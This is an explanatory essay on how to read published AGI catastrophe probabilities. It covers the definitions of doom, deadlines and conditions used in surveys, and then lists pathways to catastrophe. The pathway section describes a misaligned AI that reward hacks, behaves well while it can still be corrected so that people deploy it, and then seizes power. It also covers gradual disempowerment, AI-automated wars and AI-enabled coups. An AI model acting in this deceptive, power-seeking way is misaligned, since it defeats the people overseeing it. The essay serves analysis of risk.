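# Mapping how AGI could cause catastrophe, and why the probability is hard to estimate

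## What AGI risk estimates claim and how to read them

An AGI risk estimate, informally called "p(doom)", is the probability someone assigns to artificial general intelligence (AGI) causing a catastrophe. AGI means AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive work. The estimates published by researchers, company executives and forecasters vary enormously. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) cites the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the probability at 99.99%, and Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, who calls any figure a wild guess and thinks AI doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Part of the spread comes from different definitions of "doom". Some people mean that every human dies, while others include the death of a large share of humanity, the collapse of civilization, or a permanent loss of human control over society.

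### The dispute of autumn 2026

For years these numbers circulated mostly among specialists. On September 8, 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) gives his probability that AI will kill all humans as ">10% within the next decade". Hubinger attached no condition, so the figure presumably already accounts for whatever companies and governments end up doing. According to GDN Online, he also called the risk from existing models low and did not explain how later ones would kill everyone.

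News reports soon published other numbers alongside this one. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) noted that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had spoken in 2025 of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". His remark has no deadline and no definition of "badly". The two figures don't show that Amodei is more than twice as worried as Hubinger. A pandemic that kills a tenth of humanity would presumably count as going really badly but not as extinction, so one person could give both estimates without contradiction.

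Paul Christiano's estimates are a good case to practice on because he gave several within about ten weeks. Christiano heads the Alignment Research Center, helped invent the standard method for training chatbots on human feedback, and joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in September. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), he warned of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". *OpenAI Board Member Tells Audience an AI Accident Is the Most Likely* (Dellinger, 2026) gives Christiano's September estimate as 4% within one year and 15% within three, all things considered. Christiano acknowledged that these were subjective judgments, not based on a precise model.

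In November, at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto, Paul Christiano told the audience that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". He defined a takeover, in a passage quoted in *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), as a situation in which AI systems with goals make the decisions on Earth, as humans do today, and anyone who wanted to stop them would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. He put the chance at "something like a coin flip" if AI development continues as fast as possible. A few days later, in an interview published as *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he said the takeover risk over the next year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and significantly higher if developers take no precautions that slow them down. He was speaking as a private citizen and not for the board, according to *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next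 year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026).

In the most widely repeated line from the lectures, Christiano said that for most people in the room, "the most likely reason they will die is because of an AI accident". This ranks causes of death without giving a probability. An AI accident could be the most likely cause with a probability well below one half, because it only has to be more likely than heart disease or cancer.

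Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate for whom the lectures are named, has been the most candid about where his figures come from. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) reports that in a BBC interview in September he called 10% "not unreasonable" but added that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate". In October he told the *Guardian* that the chance of AI causing human extinction in the coming decades was 10% to 20%. *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese account of that interview, also reports a complaint from Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, that Hinton's number has no basis in science or research. Hinton answered that he wanted to convey that something extremely serious might really happen, not to make a prediction, and that nobody would get into a car that had a 10% chance of rolling over.

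| Speaker | Figure | Outcome | Period | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger, September | above 10% | AI kills all humans | ten years | none |
| Amodei, 2025 | 25% | things go "really, really badly" | none | none |
| Christiano, September | 4% and 15% | catastrophic loss of human control | one year and three years | none |
| Christiano, lecture in November | about 50% | AI takeover | three years | development as fast as possible |
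| Christiano, podcast in November | nearer 10% than 1% | AI takeover | one year | none; higher at full speed |
| Hinton, October | 10–20% | human extinction | coming decades | none |
| Shlegeris, November | maybe 20% | AI misalignment prevents normal life | one year | none |

The last row comes from Buck Shlegeris, the chief executive of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. His full sentence, which Dellinger quotes, covers death, enslavement and collateral damage, such as a major war or the release of a bioweapon. The estimate looks like the most alarming in the table because it is twice Hubinger's threshold in a tenth of the time, but most of the futures it covers have survivors.

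### The terms

Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people in nearly every domain. It is a higher threshold than AGI, but how much higher depends on how an author defines the two. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* is unusually explicit, defining the lower threshold as AI that can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and the upper as AI obviously smarter than the top human geniuses in 90% of fields. The post gives even odds that the gap between them lasts less than four years, and a 25% chance that it lasts ten years or more. A forecast about "advanced AI" that doesn't specify its threshold could therefore be off by a decade, apart from any disagreement about danger.

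Misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims its developers or users did not intend. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, stop or replace the AI systems that matter. Either can happen without the other, since operators may still be able to switch off and repair a misaligned program, and people could in principle lose control of systems that go on treating them well. Christiano regards even the latter as a disaster, because he thinks an AI takeover ends human self-determination whether or not anyone dies. In a September statement quoted by Axios, he also said he expects people to lose control of superintelligence permanently if companies build it without more robust alignment, and that if this happens "then most people could die".

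A pathway is a sequence of events that runs from the development of AI to a stated harm. Scribner describes two broad families of pathways. In one, people turn very powerful AI into a weapon, and in the other, they lose control of it. A risk map is a diagram or structured list that shows several pathways, the events on each, and how those events depend on one another.

### Two meanings of probability

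Some probabilities are frequencies. A fair die lands on four in about one roll in six, which anyone can check by rolling it six hundred times and counting the fours. Insurers price crash risk the same way, using records of many cars.

A probability can also be a degree of belief, meaning how confident a person is in a claim given everything they know. Someone who gives an event a 10% chance should be as willing to bet on it as on drawing the one red ball from a bag of ten. The event doesn't have to be repeatable. People often hold degrees of belief about a single election or court case, although they can at least look at earlier elections and trials.

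There is no such record for AGI, so every figure in the table is a degree of belief. Hinton's car comparison obscures this a little, because a 10% rollover risk sounds like something an engineer measured. Huang has a point about where the number comes from, but he can't use it to defend a low number, which has no frequency behind it either. 凤凰网's *“AI教父”辛顿* (2026), which covers the BBC interview, reports Hinton saying that an estimate of just 1% would be silly, and also that nobody knows how to estimate the risk. That sounds inconsistent, but the charitable reading is that 1% amounts to 99% confidence in a good result, and ignorance is a poor reason for so much confidence. It's less clear why someone who doesn't know the risk should choose 10% over 3% or 30%.

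Ordinary forecasts can be tested. Harford describes the approach of Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting, which is to tie the prediction to an objective measure, set a deadline and wait. This doesn't work well for extinction, because nobody would be left to confirm a correct forecast, and survival is only weak evidence against one. Suppose one person puts the risk of extinction over the coming decade at 10%, another puts it at 1%, and the decade passes safely. The first gave survival a 90% chance and the second gave it 99%, so the evidence favors the second by a factor of only 1.1. Forecasting panels partly address this problem by also predicting smaller harms that would show up sooner.

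### Three rules for combining probabilities

A person's degrees of belief must be consistent with one another, even if the person may be free to choose any one of them. Most of the constraints come from three rules of arithmetic. The examples that follow use invented numbers, and the outcome in each is an AI-caused disaster that kills more than a tenth of humanity within some fixed period.

One way to estimate the risk is to multiply probabilities along a chain of events. Suppose there is a 50% chance that someone builds AGI in the period, a 20% chance that people lose control of it if it is built, and a 40% chance that the disaster follows if they lose control. The chance of the whole chain is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.04, or 4%. The 20% and the 40% are conditional probabilities, meaning that each is the chance of an event given that the earlier ones have happened. The usual mistake is to use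 an unconditional probability instead. In this example, the overall chance of losing control is 10% (half of 20%). Using that 10% in place of the 20% counts the doubt about AGI arriving twice and gives 2%.

A similar rough check works for Christiano's remarks. He told Patel that there is maybe a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if development does not slow. He also expects people to lose control of superintelligence unless alignment improves, which suggests he puts the odds of that above one half. Multiplying the two gives more than about 17%, consistent with his "significantly more" than 10% at full speed. The comparison is loose because superintelligence might arrive late in the year and the takeover after the year ends, and he didn't present his figure as a product of the two estimates.

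**The chance of at least one of two routes is the sum of their chances minus the overlap.** Suppose the disaster has a 4% chance of happening through the chain above and a 3% chance of happening through people using AI to make a pathogen, and that both happen in 1% of futures. The chance of at least one is 4 + 3 − 1 = 6%. Adding without subtracting gives 7% because it counts the shared futures twice. The error is small when the probabilities are small, but it grows quickly as they rise. Two routes at 60% each would add up to 120%.

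Adding the probabilities of two kinds of catastrophe gives the correct total only if the two can't occur in the same future. *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too* includes a table that splits AGI-related catastrophe into two columns, at 9.1% and 16.9%, with a total of 26.0%. If both kinds could occur in the same future, and did so independently, the total would be about 24.5%. The table's rows also sum to 26.0%, with 11.7% for existential catastrophes and 14.3% for recoverable ones. Adding the rows seems safe, since humanity either recovers from a catastrophe or doesn't.

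**An overall risk estimate should average over scenarios, weighting each by its probability.** If AI progress has a 30% chance of being fast and a 70% chance of being slow, and the chance of disaster is 10% with fast progress and 2% with slow, the overall chance is 0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 2% = 4.4%. The fivefold gap is realistic as a summary of opinion, since the forecasters in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* thought a global catastrophe from AI was roughly five times as likely with rapid progress as with slow progress. Someone who accepts the 10% and the 2% but thinks fast progress is 80% likely gets 8.4%, nearly double, without disagreeing about how dangerous AI is in either scenario.

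This rule also helps with Christiano's two three-year figures, 15% in September and a coin flip in November. The coin flip applies only to the scenario of fastest development, so both figures could describe one unchanged view, but it seems more likely that he changed his mind during the autumn. An unchanged view would require him to think fastest development no more than 30% likely. At 30%, the risk in every other scenario would have to be zero, since 0.3 × 50% already equals 15%. Yet he said in the lecture that the risk stays "exceptionally high" even with realistic policy responses. Constantin reports that Christiano pointed to hundreds of mathematical results from OpenAI and Anthropic systems in about a month, and Gibbs (2026), in *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*, quotes him calling the field's recent trajectory "extremely alarming".

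### What a risk map adds to a number

Two people can both put the chance of an AI catastrophe this decade at 10% for different reasons. One might think AGI has a 20% chance of arriving this decade and a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe if it does. The other might think it has a 50% chance of arriving and a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe if it does. If both come to believe that AGI has arrived, the first person's estimate rises to 50% and the second's to 20%. They would probably have wanted different policies even before then, but comparing their overall estimates would not have shown this.

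A map shows such differences because it lists each assumption separately, with its own probability. Christiano's statements can be broken down this way, but Hubinger's post can't. In Christiano's account, AI systems automate AI research, and the better AI that results speeds up the research further, which may lead to superintelligence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, quotes the remaining steps: at some point developers can no longer control what they are producing, their risk assessment may be too immature to notice, and slowing down is painful because thieves could steal the models from poorly secured labs. A skeptic can accept most of these steps but doubt, for instance, that automated research speeds up so sharply. Christiano himself calls his forecast of when full automation will arrive extremely uncertain, with a range from several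 months to several years.

Two people who disagree can sometimes identify why. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), a conversation Patel hosted in November, the AI researchers Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil agreed on more than Patel had expected. They differed mainly over whether an intelligence explosion, the runaway version of that research loop, would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil put the probability at around 20% and Kokotajlo put it above 50%. Another crux, meaning a question whose answer would substantially change someone's overall estimate, was how well such AIs would treat people, and whether the fairly nice behavior of current models is good evidence about that.

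With some invented figures it's possible to see how the two questions interact. Let the chance of catastrophe be 5% if no explosion happens. If one does happen, let it be 10% for someone who expects AIs to treat people well and 30% for someone who doesn't. The averaging rule gives the overall risk:

| Chance of an explosion | AIs probably treat people well (10%) | AIs may well not (30%) |
|---|---|---|
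| 20% | 6% | 10% |
| 50% | 7.5% | 17.5% |

Moving from Erdil's probability to 50% raises the total by 1.5 percentage points for an optimist about how AIs will behave, and by 7.5 points for a pessimist. On these figures, a change in timelines would hardly affect an optimist's p(doom).

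## Choosing the outcome, the deadline and the conditions

The optimist and the pessimist in the last table estimated the same outcome over the same period. Most published figures are answers to different questions, and rewording a question can change an estimate more than a change in the forecaster's views about AI would.

*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports forecasts from 22 people who disagreed about the danger. The concerned group, all domain experts, put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%. The skeptics, mostly superforecasters (generalists with a proven forecasting record), put it at 0.12%. The organizers also asked about the chance that more than 60% of humanity would die within some five-year period before 2100, and the medians were 32% for the concerned group and 1% for the skeptics. The skeptics' number is about eight times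 higher on this broader question, and the gap between the groups shrinks from about 170-fold to 32-fold. Some of the increase may reflect risks other than AI, since the published wording of the broader question doesn't specify a cause of death.

### Which outcome

In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) distinguish three permanent outcomes, which they call endpoints: extinction, irreversible civilizational collapse and permanent human disempowerment. Forecasters also ask about mass death and about large harms that the world would recover from.

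| Outcome | What has to happen | What falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | no humans are left alive | billions die but some people survive |
| Irreversible collapse | civilization loses for good the capacity to sustain or rebuild a viable future | a collapse that lasts centuries before recovery |
| Permanent disempowerment | people lose influence over civilization's direction, and any realistic way to regain it | people delegate decisions to AI but can take them back |
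| Mass death | for example, more than 10% of humanity dies within five years | the same number of deaths spread over decades |
| Large recoverable harm | for example, an event that kills 50 people or does $100 billion of damage | smaller accidents |

The three endpoints can overlap, but evidence for one isn't automatically evidence for another. For example, humanity could be disempowered without anyone dying. Anyone arguing that AGI could cause extinction has to explain why no group would survive, given that people live all over the world and differ in how much they depend on modern infrastructure.

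Permanence is hard to include in a forecast because nobody can observe it by a deadline. Sienicki and Sienicki note that a society's failure to recover by some date doesn't prove it never will. To handle this problem, the adversarial collaboration defined an unrecoverable collapse as one that begins before 2100 and keeps world output below $1 trillion a year, or the population below 1 million, for at least a million years. This definition is precise, but nobody alive today could verify that a collapse met it.

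The collaboration counted only extinction and this kind of collapse as existential catastrophes. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt objected that this definition covers only about a quarter of the existential catastrophe he expects from AI takeover. In a typical takeover, he expects the economy to grow massively and whoever is in power to keep some humans around. By his estimate, a 5% risk under the collaboration's definition would rise to about 20% if such takeovers counted. Jhrosenberg replied in *All of Jhrosenberg's Comments + Replies* that the organizers had wanted a broader definition but struggled to find satisfying criteria for an "unrecoverable dystopia".

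A still broader definition counts any future that falls short of humanity's potential as a catastrophe. In a comment on *Existential risk from AI survey results*, one respondent argued that this definition warrants especially high probabilities, because people are unlikely to set things up perfectly and small differences in the setup could have huge effects. Someone using it may give a high p(doom) while expecting a future that most people alive today would be happy to live in.

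### Existential risk with and without a disaster

Many estimates start with a disaster and then ask whether humanity recovers. Sienicki and Sienicki show what this leaves out by splitting existential risk into two parts:

P(E) = P(C) × (1 − Q) + P(E without C)

E is the event that at least one of the three endpoints happens. C is a civilization-scale catastrophe involving AI, and Q is the chance of avoiding all three endpoints if that catastrophe occurs. The last term covers cases where an endpoint happens without such a catastrophe.

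Their main example of the last term is gradual disempowerment, in which organizations hand decisions to AI systems because the systems are more capable or reliable. Each handover may be reasonable, but together they could weaken the institutions through which people challenge decisions and change course. If people also lost every realistic way of restoring those institutions, the outcome would be existential even if no disaster had occurred.

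The numbers in this example are invented, because Sienicki and Sienicki don't estimate any of these quantities. Suppose the catastrophe has a 10% chance and Q is 80%. The risk that passes through the catastrophe is then 10% × (1 − 80%) = 2%. If gradual disempowerment and similar outcomes add 3%, the total is 5%. Someone who considered only the catastrophe would put the risk at 2%, less than half the total.

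Q is the chance that a catastrophe leads to at least one of the three endpoints. Multiplying the chances of avoiding each endpoint gives the chance of avoiding all three only if the endpoints are independent. Suppose that after a catastrophe there is a 5% chance of extinction, a 10% chance of irreversible collapse and a 10% chance of permanent disempowerment. The chance of at least one is anywhere from 10% to 25%, depending on how much they overlap.

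Q can also get worse when the world gets safer. In the example, the 10% chance of catastrophe consists of 8 percentage points for recoverable catastrophes and 2 for unrecoverable ones. Suppose a safety measure prevents half of the recoverable catastrophes and a quarter of the unrecoverable ones, leaving 4 and 1.5 points. The chance of recovery after a catastrophe falls from 80% to about 73%, but the existential risk from catastrophes also falls, from 2% to 1.5%.

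### How a low threshold produces high figures

The effect of the chosen outcome is easiest to see in a large expert survey by researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 kinds of AI risk, from discrimination and fraud to misalignment. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's ratings and reasons, and then revise their answers. There were three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them. Experts rated only the risks they had relevant knowledge of, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters.

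For each risk, the experts spread 100 points across five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. They did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", organizations and governments continue existing practices but add no AI-specific mitigations. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to address the risks. Under business as usual, the average probability of catastrophic harm was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. With pragmatic mitigations, it was above 10% for five risks and at least 5% for all 24.

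These are the five risks with the highest average severity:

| Risk | Catastrophic harm by 2030, business as usual (95% interval) | With pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralization | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | 5–10% |

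They are not the five most likely to be catastrophic. Under business as usual, misalignment has about a 17% chance of being catastrophic, well above the chance for false information.

The estimate of a 21.5% chance of catastrophe within five years used a much lower threshold than most discussions of existential risk. Harm was catastrophic if it caused more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable intangible damage, such as a global collapse of democracy. MIT FutureTech, the MIT group involved in the study, states on its results page that experts were to use the highest severity level if several kinds of harm were possible. A risk could therefore qualify as catastrophic through any one of the scale's ten kinds of harm, such as financial loss, without causing mass death.

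The financial threshold is probably the easiest to meet. The researchers first set it at $10 billion, then raised it after pilot testing because some risks already cause more damage than that every year. The higher threshold of $100 billion is still only $20 billion a year if losses accumulate over the five years. Some experts use that annual figure in their written comments, and one says AI-enabled financial scams have already passed it. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* puts losses from cyber-enabled crime reported to the FBI in 2025 at nearly $21 billion. Five years at that rate would come to about $105 billion, although AI plays a part in only some of those crimes.

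The survey question doesn't specify whether to add losses up in this way. Experts estimated how likely each level of harm was "to occur from [Risk Name] over the next 5 years", so some could have pictured a single disaster while others totaled thousands of frauds. One expert complained that the loss would count as catastrophic if a million software engineers who had earned $100,000 each were out of work for a year, even if society was flourishing.

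Forecasting tournaments that set the threshold at 800 million deaths produced estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030. Saeri and colleagues attribute the gap to their more lenient definition, but that can't be the whole explanation because the respondents also differed. The Delphi panel consisted of AI risk specialists rating their own areas, some of whom had nominated themselves. The researchers acknowledge that domain experts often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than superforecasters do. But the threshold has a large effect even when the respondents are the same. The experts in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gave a 62% chance by 2050 to an event that kills 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. They gave a 1% to 5% chance, depending on how fast AI progresses, to an AI catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity.

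The finding about 18 risks also does not show that a catastrophe is nearly certain. If each risk had a 10% chance and all 18 were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%. But Saeri and colleagues did not assess that joint probability, and they warn that the outcomes are likely to be correlated. The categories also overlap, since an AI system that helps someone make a bioweapon fits under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. The 10% line is a reference level the researchers chose, and they note that small changes to the scale could move individual risks across it.

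### The deadline

The experts in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gave probabilities for the same outcome by three different deadlines, which shows how the deadline affects the estimate. The outcome is an AI-related catastrophe in which more than 10% of people die within five years.

| AI progress by 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

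Moving the deadline from 2030 to 2100 raises the figure tenfold if progress is rapid and 25-fold if it is slow. An estimate of "1% risk" could therefore be based on rapid progress with a deadline four years away, or on slow progress with a mid-century deadline.

Converting estimates to an annual rate is a poor way to make them comparable. In the rapid scenario, the figures imply a risk of roughly 0.2% a year until 2050 and 0.1% a year after that. Extending the earlier rate to 2100 would give about 15% instead of the experts' 10%. The same calculation in the slow scenario gives about 1.3% instead of 2%, so the error can go in either direction. The slow scenario's result is probably too low because "slow" describes progress only up to 2030, and the forecasters presumably allowed for AI speeding up later.

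### What the figure takes for granted

Some forecasts, like Hubinger's, come with no conditions. Others, like Christiano's coin flip, apply only if AI develops as fast as possible.

Conditions about AI progress can include substantial assumptions about what AI can do. The "rapid" scenario in the table describes AI that can match or surpass the best humans across cognitive and physical tasks, a higher bar than AGI as most people define it. In the "slow" scenario, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers. Neither row gives the overall risk, which also depends on how likely each scenario is and on the scenarios in between.

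Estimates that assume AGI arrives by a certain date also depend on when it arrives. Suppose someone gives a 20% chance of catastrophe by 2050, given AGI by 2050. If AGI arrives in 2030, there are twenty years in which the catastrophe could happen, but if it arrives in 2049, there is only one. Two people who agree about how dangerous AGI is could therefore give different answers because they expect it at different times. Asking about a fixed period after AGI arrives, such as ten years, removes this difference.

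Policy conditions are harder to spot because people often leave them unstated. In the Delphi study, pragmatic mitigations cut the probability for dangerous capabilities from 21.5% to 12%. Someone who thinks the two scenarios are equally likely, and that no others are possible, should put the overall risk at about 17%. That estimate assumes the experts all had the same mitigations in mind, but Saeri and colleagues kept the description short on purpose and accept that different experts may have imagined different policies.

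Forecasters also did not expect business as usual. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave a 50% chance that the US, UK or EU would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. In June 2026, the US government issued an export-control directive that suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. If that counts as a new AI-specific mitigation, the business-as-usual condition failed within a year of the survey's first round. The experts' figures would then no longer be forecasts for the actual world, but they would still be useful for judging the value of mitigations.

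### What counts as caused by AI

Suppose an automated warning system mistakes a military exercise for an attack, officers have too little time to check, and a government responds with a nuclear strike. The AI system, the officers, the government and the weapons all contributed to the war. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish AI-driven harm, in which a system's own decisions cause much of the damage, from AI-enabled harm, in which a person uses AI to do something harmful. They call harm "sociotechnical" when it arises from the way people, institutions and AI systems interact. The categories overlap, but this war is mostly sociotechnical, so a forecaster who counts only AI-driven harm will leave the war out.

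Two people can agree on all the facts and still give different probabilities for an epidemic caused by AI, because they disagree about what counts as caused by AI. Suppose the chance of terrorists releasing a deadly pathogen this decade would be 2% without AI and is 3% with it, and that any terrorists who try will use a chatbot at some point. Counting every attack in which AI played a part gives 3%, while counting only the risk that AI added gives 1%. If an attack did happen, it would also be hard to tell whether it would have happened without AI.

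One Delphi expert raised this problem, asking whether the study meant absolute harm or "a causal contrast with some non-AI status quo". The expert's example was a statistical estimate of kidney function that overrates the health of some patients, who then miss out on transplants and may die. How much harm the estimate does depends on the alternative, which might be an expensive blood test that the same patients might not get because their insurance doesn't cover it.

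The same dispute appears in forecasts of global catastrophe. Assuming rapid progress, the median expert in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gave a 10% chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2100 and a 15% chance of one from any cause. The median expert attributed 67% of the total risk to AI with rapid progress and about 30% with slow progress. Those who attributed more to AI argued that it is becoming involved in every route to catastrophe, while others saw the non-AI routes as substantial risks in their own right. The disagreement has a limited effect on the forecast, because even if every catastrophe counted as AI-related, the median could rise only from 10% to about 15%. When the cause is likely to be disputed, it helps to ask for the any-cause figure too, because it can be checked without settling that dispute.

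### Restating a vague claim

Even a question with a death toll and a time limit can be too vague to answer. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will AI cause a major catastrophic event that kills millions of people* (2025) is a proposed forecasting question with a ten-year horizon, but its description is just a link to a news story, with no explanation of what would count as AI "causing" the event. One commenter suggested asking what percentage of countries will adopt AI regulations to prevent such catastrophes, which would be much easier to check but concerns regulation rather than the likelihood of a catastrophe.

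*These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe*, an Axios news report on the Delphi study, opens by giving a one-in-five chance that, within five years, AI will either acquire dangerous capabilities related to weapons or do mass harm "that could kill millions". It takes five steps to turn this claim into a question a person could answer.

1. Describe the event so that a stranger could tell whether it had happened. "Could kill millions" describes a possibility, and an AI system can gain a dangerous capability without hurting anyone. The sentence also seems to merge two of the study's risks, dangerous capabilities at 21.5% and weapons and cyberattacks at 21.0%. If it really meant either one, the chance would be somewhere between 21.5% and 42.5%. The restatement should pick one risk and a number of deaths, say more than 1 million.
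2. Fix the dates. The five years started when the survey did, so they end in September 2030, not five years after the article.
3. State the conditions. The one-in-five figure assumes no additional AI-specific mitigations. A question about what will actually happen should drop that assumption.
4. Say how much AI has to contribute. One workable rule is that the deaths would probably not have happened without the AI system, in the judgment of a panel chosen in advance.
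5. Check whose probability it is and which question they answered. The 21.5% is an average among experts who rated that risk, and their question included financial and intangible harm.

The study measured how likely experts thought it was that dangerous AI capabilities would cause more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or comparable harm by September 2030 if organizations and governments added no AI-specific mitigations. Their average estimate was 21.5%.

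Most readers of the article probably wanted to know how likely it is that more than 1 million people will die by September 2030 in a disaster that would probably not have happened without an AI system's dangerous capabilities. Saeri and colleagues didn't ask this. The same experts should put that probability below 21.5%, because deaths were only one way of reaching the catastrophic level and the experts expected mitigations to lower the risk. How far below depends on how many of them were thinking of financial losses rather than deaths.

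## Listing the ways AGI could lead to catastrophe

Even when a question about AI catastrophe is well worded, forecasters still have to work out how a catastrophe could happen. A forecaster who thinks only of rogue machines will leave out terrorism and unplanned wars. Most published accounts fall into five categories: sudden takeover by misaligned AI, gradual loss of control, deliberate misuse, conflict between states or firms, and seizure of power by a small group.

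### Sudden takeover by misaligned systems

In the usual account, the trouble starts in training. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews several versions of the argument, which together give this chain:

1. Developers train a system by rewarding answers that people rate highly.
2. The system learns to recognize its situation and to earn high ratings in ways the developers didn't intend, which researchers call reward hacking.
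3. It develops goals that differ from the developers' goals.
4. It behaves well while people can still correct it, so they trust it and deploy it.
5. Once it is able to, it seizes power, and people permanently lose control or die.

Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, uses two ideas to explain why an AI system with odd goals would seek power. The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal, so a very capable AI needn't share human values. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that power and resources are useful for almost any goal, so systems with very different goals would tend to seek them. An AI could therefore take over without being hostile toward people.

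*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) questions how much misalignment the argument needs. It wouldn't be surprising if AI agents were somewhat misaligned, but a slightly misaligned agent might still regard the disempowerment of humanity as terrible. For a takeover to happen, the agent must care far too little about human disempowerment, or value some achievable goal enough to outweigh the harm. Estimating the probability of this pathway requires a probability for misalignment that severe, which should be lower than the probability of any misalignment.

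Another common objection is that an AI would need to have wants before it could want to kill everyone. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Gowers (2026) recalls that this was his main argument in January 2025, and he now thinks most of his arguments at the time already had standard rebuttals. Chin's version of the pathway requires only that the AI be competent enough to carry out plans that end in catastrophe. The objection also barely applies to the other four families, in which people supply the motives or no motive is needed.

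### Gradual loss of control

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a path to catastrophe that doesn't require any AI system to plot anything. They argue that economies and governments serve people fairly well partly because they depend on people. Pay for labor accounts for about 60% of US output and consumer spending for about 70%, so companies need people to make things and to buy them.

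On this pathway, AI becomes better and cheaper than human workers, and firms that keep people in charge lose business to firms that don't. Households earn less, so firms produce less of what they want. Governments funded by taxes on AI profits have less reason to listen to citizens. Companies use their growing wealth to influence policy and public opinion, which speeds up the replacement of people. Eventually people can no longer command resources or influence decisions. In the milder version, people stay rich while AI operations take up almost all economic activity. In the harsher version, AI systems outbid people for land and energy until people can't afford necessities.

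Kulveit and colleagues argue that people may fail to stop this even if they notice it, because anyone who resists loses ground to those who don't, and because people can't easily use one institution to protect another when both are under the same pressure. The first cause is also hard to block because, as Chin points out, it is useful AI that most people want.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) instead criticizes gradual scenarios, including the one from Kulveit and colleagues, for assuming that AI progress would continue without interruption while people lose their place in society. If mass unemployment led to unrest, or if customers could no longer pay for the products that fund AI research, progress might stall before the scenario's last steps.

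### Misuse, war and seizure of power

Misuse is the simplest causal chain. A developer releases a model that is useful for both medicine and weapons, someone who wants to do harm gets access, and the model helps with steps that person couldn't otherwise manage. The person then carries out an attack, and defenses fail to contain it. The AI does what its user asks throughout, so better alignment with the user's wishes wouldn't help.

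The most uncertain quantity on this pathway is "uplift", meaning how much more a person can do with the AI than without it. Sienicki and Sienicki note that measuring uplift requires comparing people who use the AI with similar people who use ordinary tools and sources. They also note that doing better on an information task doesn't show that someone could succeed in a laboratory. Cyberattacks follow a similar chain but can take place entirely on computers, and the damage depends heavily on the target.

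The conflict pathway starts with rivalry between countries. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes a scenario in which automation makes countries self-sufficient, so they trade less and have less to lose from war. They replace soldiers with drones under AI command. Leaders who want to look tough write "red lines" into the drones' software, and when one side crosses a line, the other side's drones attack automatically. Each attack crosses further lines, and reversing course would make leaders look weak. The war spreads across the world and kills almost everyone.

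Companies can play the same role as states. In another of Critch and Tsimerman's stories, robotics firms build fleets that can mine, manufacture and fight without outside help. One firm counterattacks a foreign country without permission, its own government sends in the military, and other firms turn on their governments. Finally, one of these firms releases a pathogen, hoping to bargain with a vaccine that only it has. Racing can also make the other pathways more likely, for example if a lab that fears falling behind deploys a system before testing it properly.

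A small group trying to seize power has usually needed help from many people, such as soldiers, police and officials, who might refuse. If AI could do their work, whoever controlled the strongest systems would not need their consent. The group could then use AI for surveillance, persuasion and force, and disable the courts and elections that might remove it from power. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that concentrated power is not a catastrophe by itself, so an estimate has to explain why checks like these would fail.

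Anthropic also counts a global takeover by a group of people using AI, "including Anthropic employees or Anthropic itself", among the most catastrophic outcomes. *Constitutional adapters* (2026) reproduces this view from Anthropic's constitution, which describes how its Claude models should behave. A human coup could also lead to an AI takeover, because the plotters would have to trust their AI systems with the use of force and would have few people to keep those systems in check.

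### How published lists divide the space

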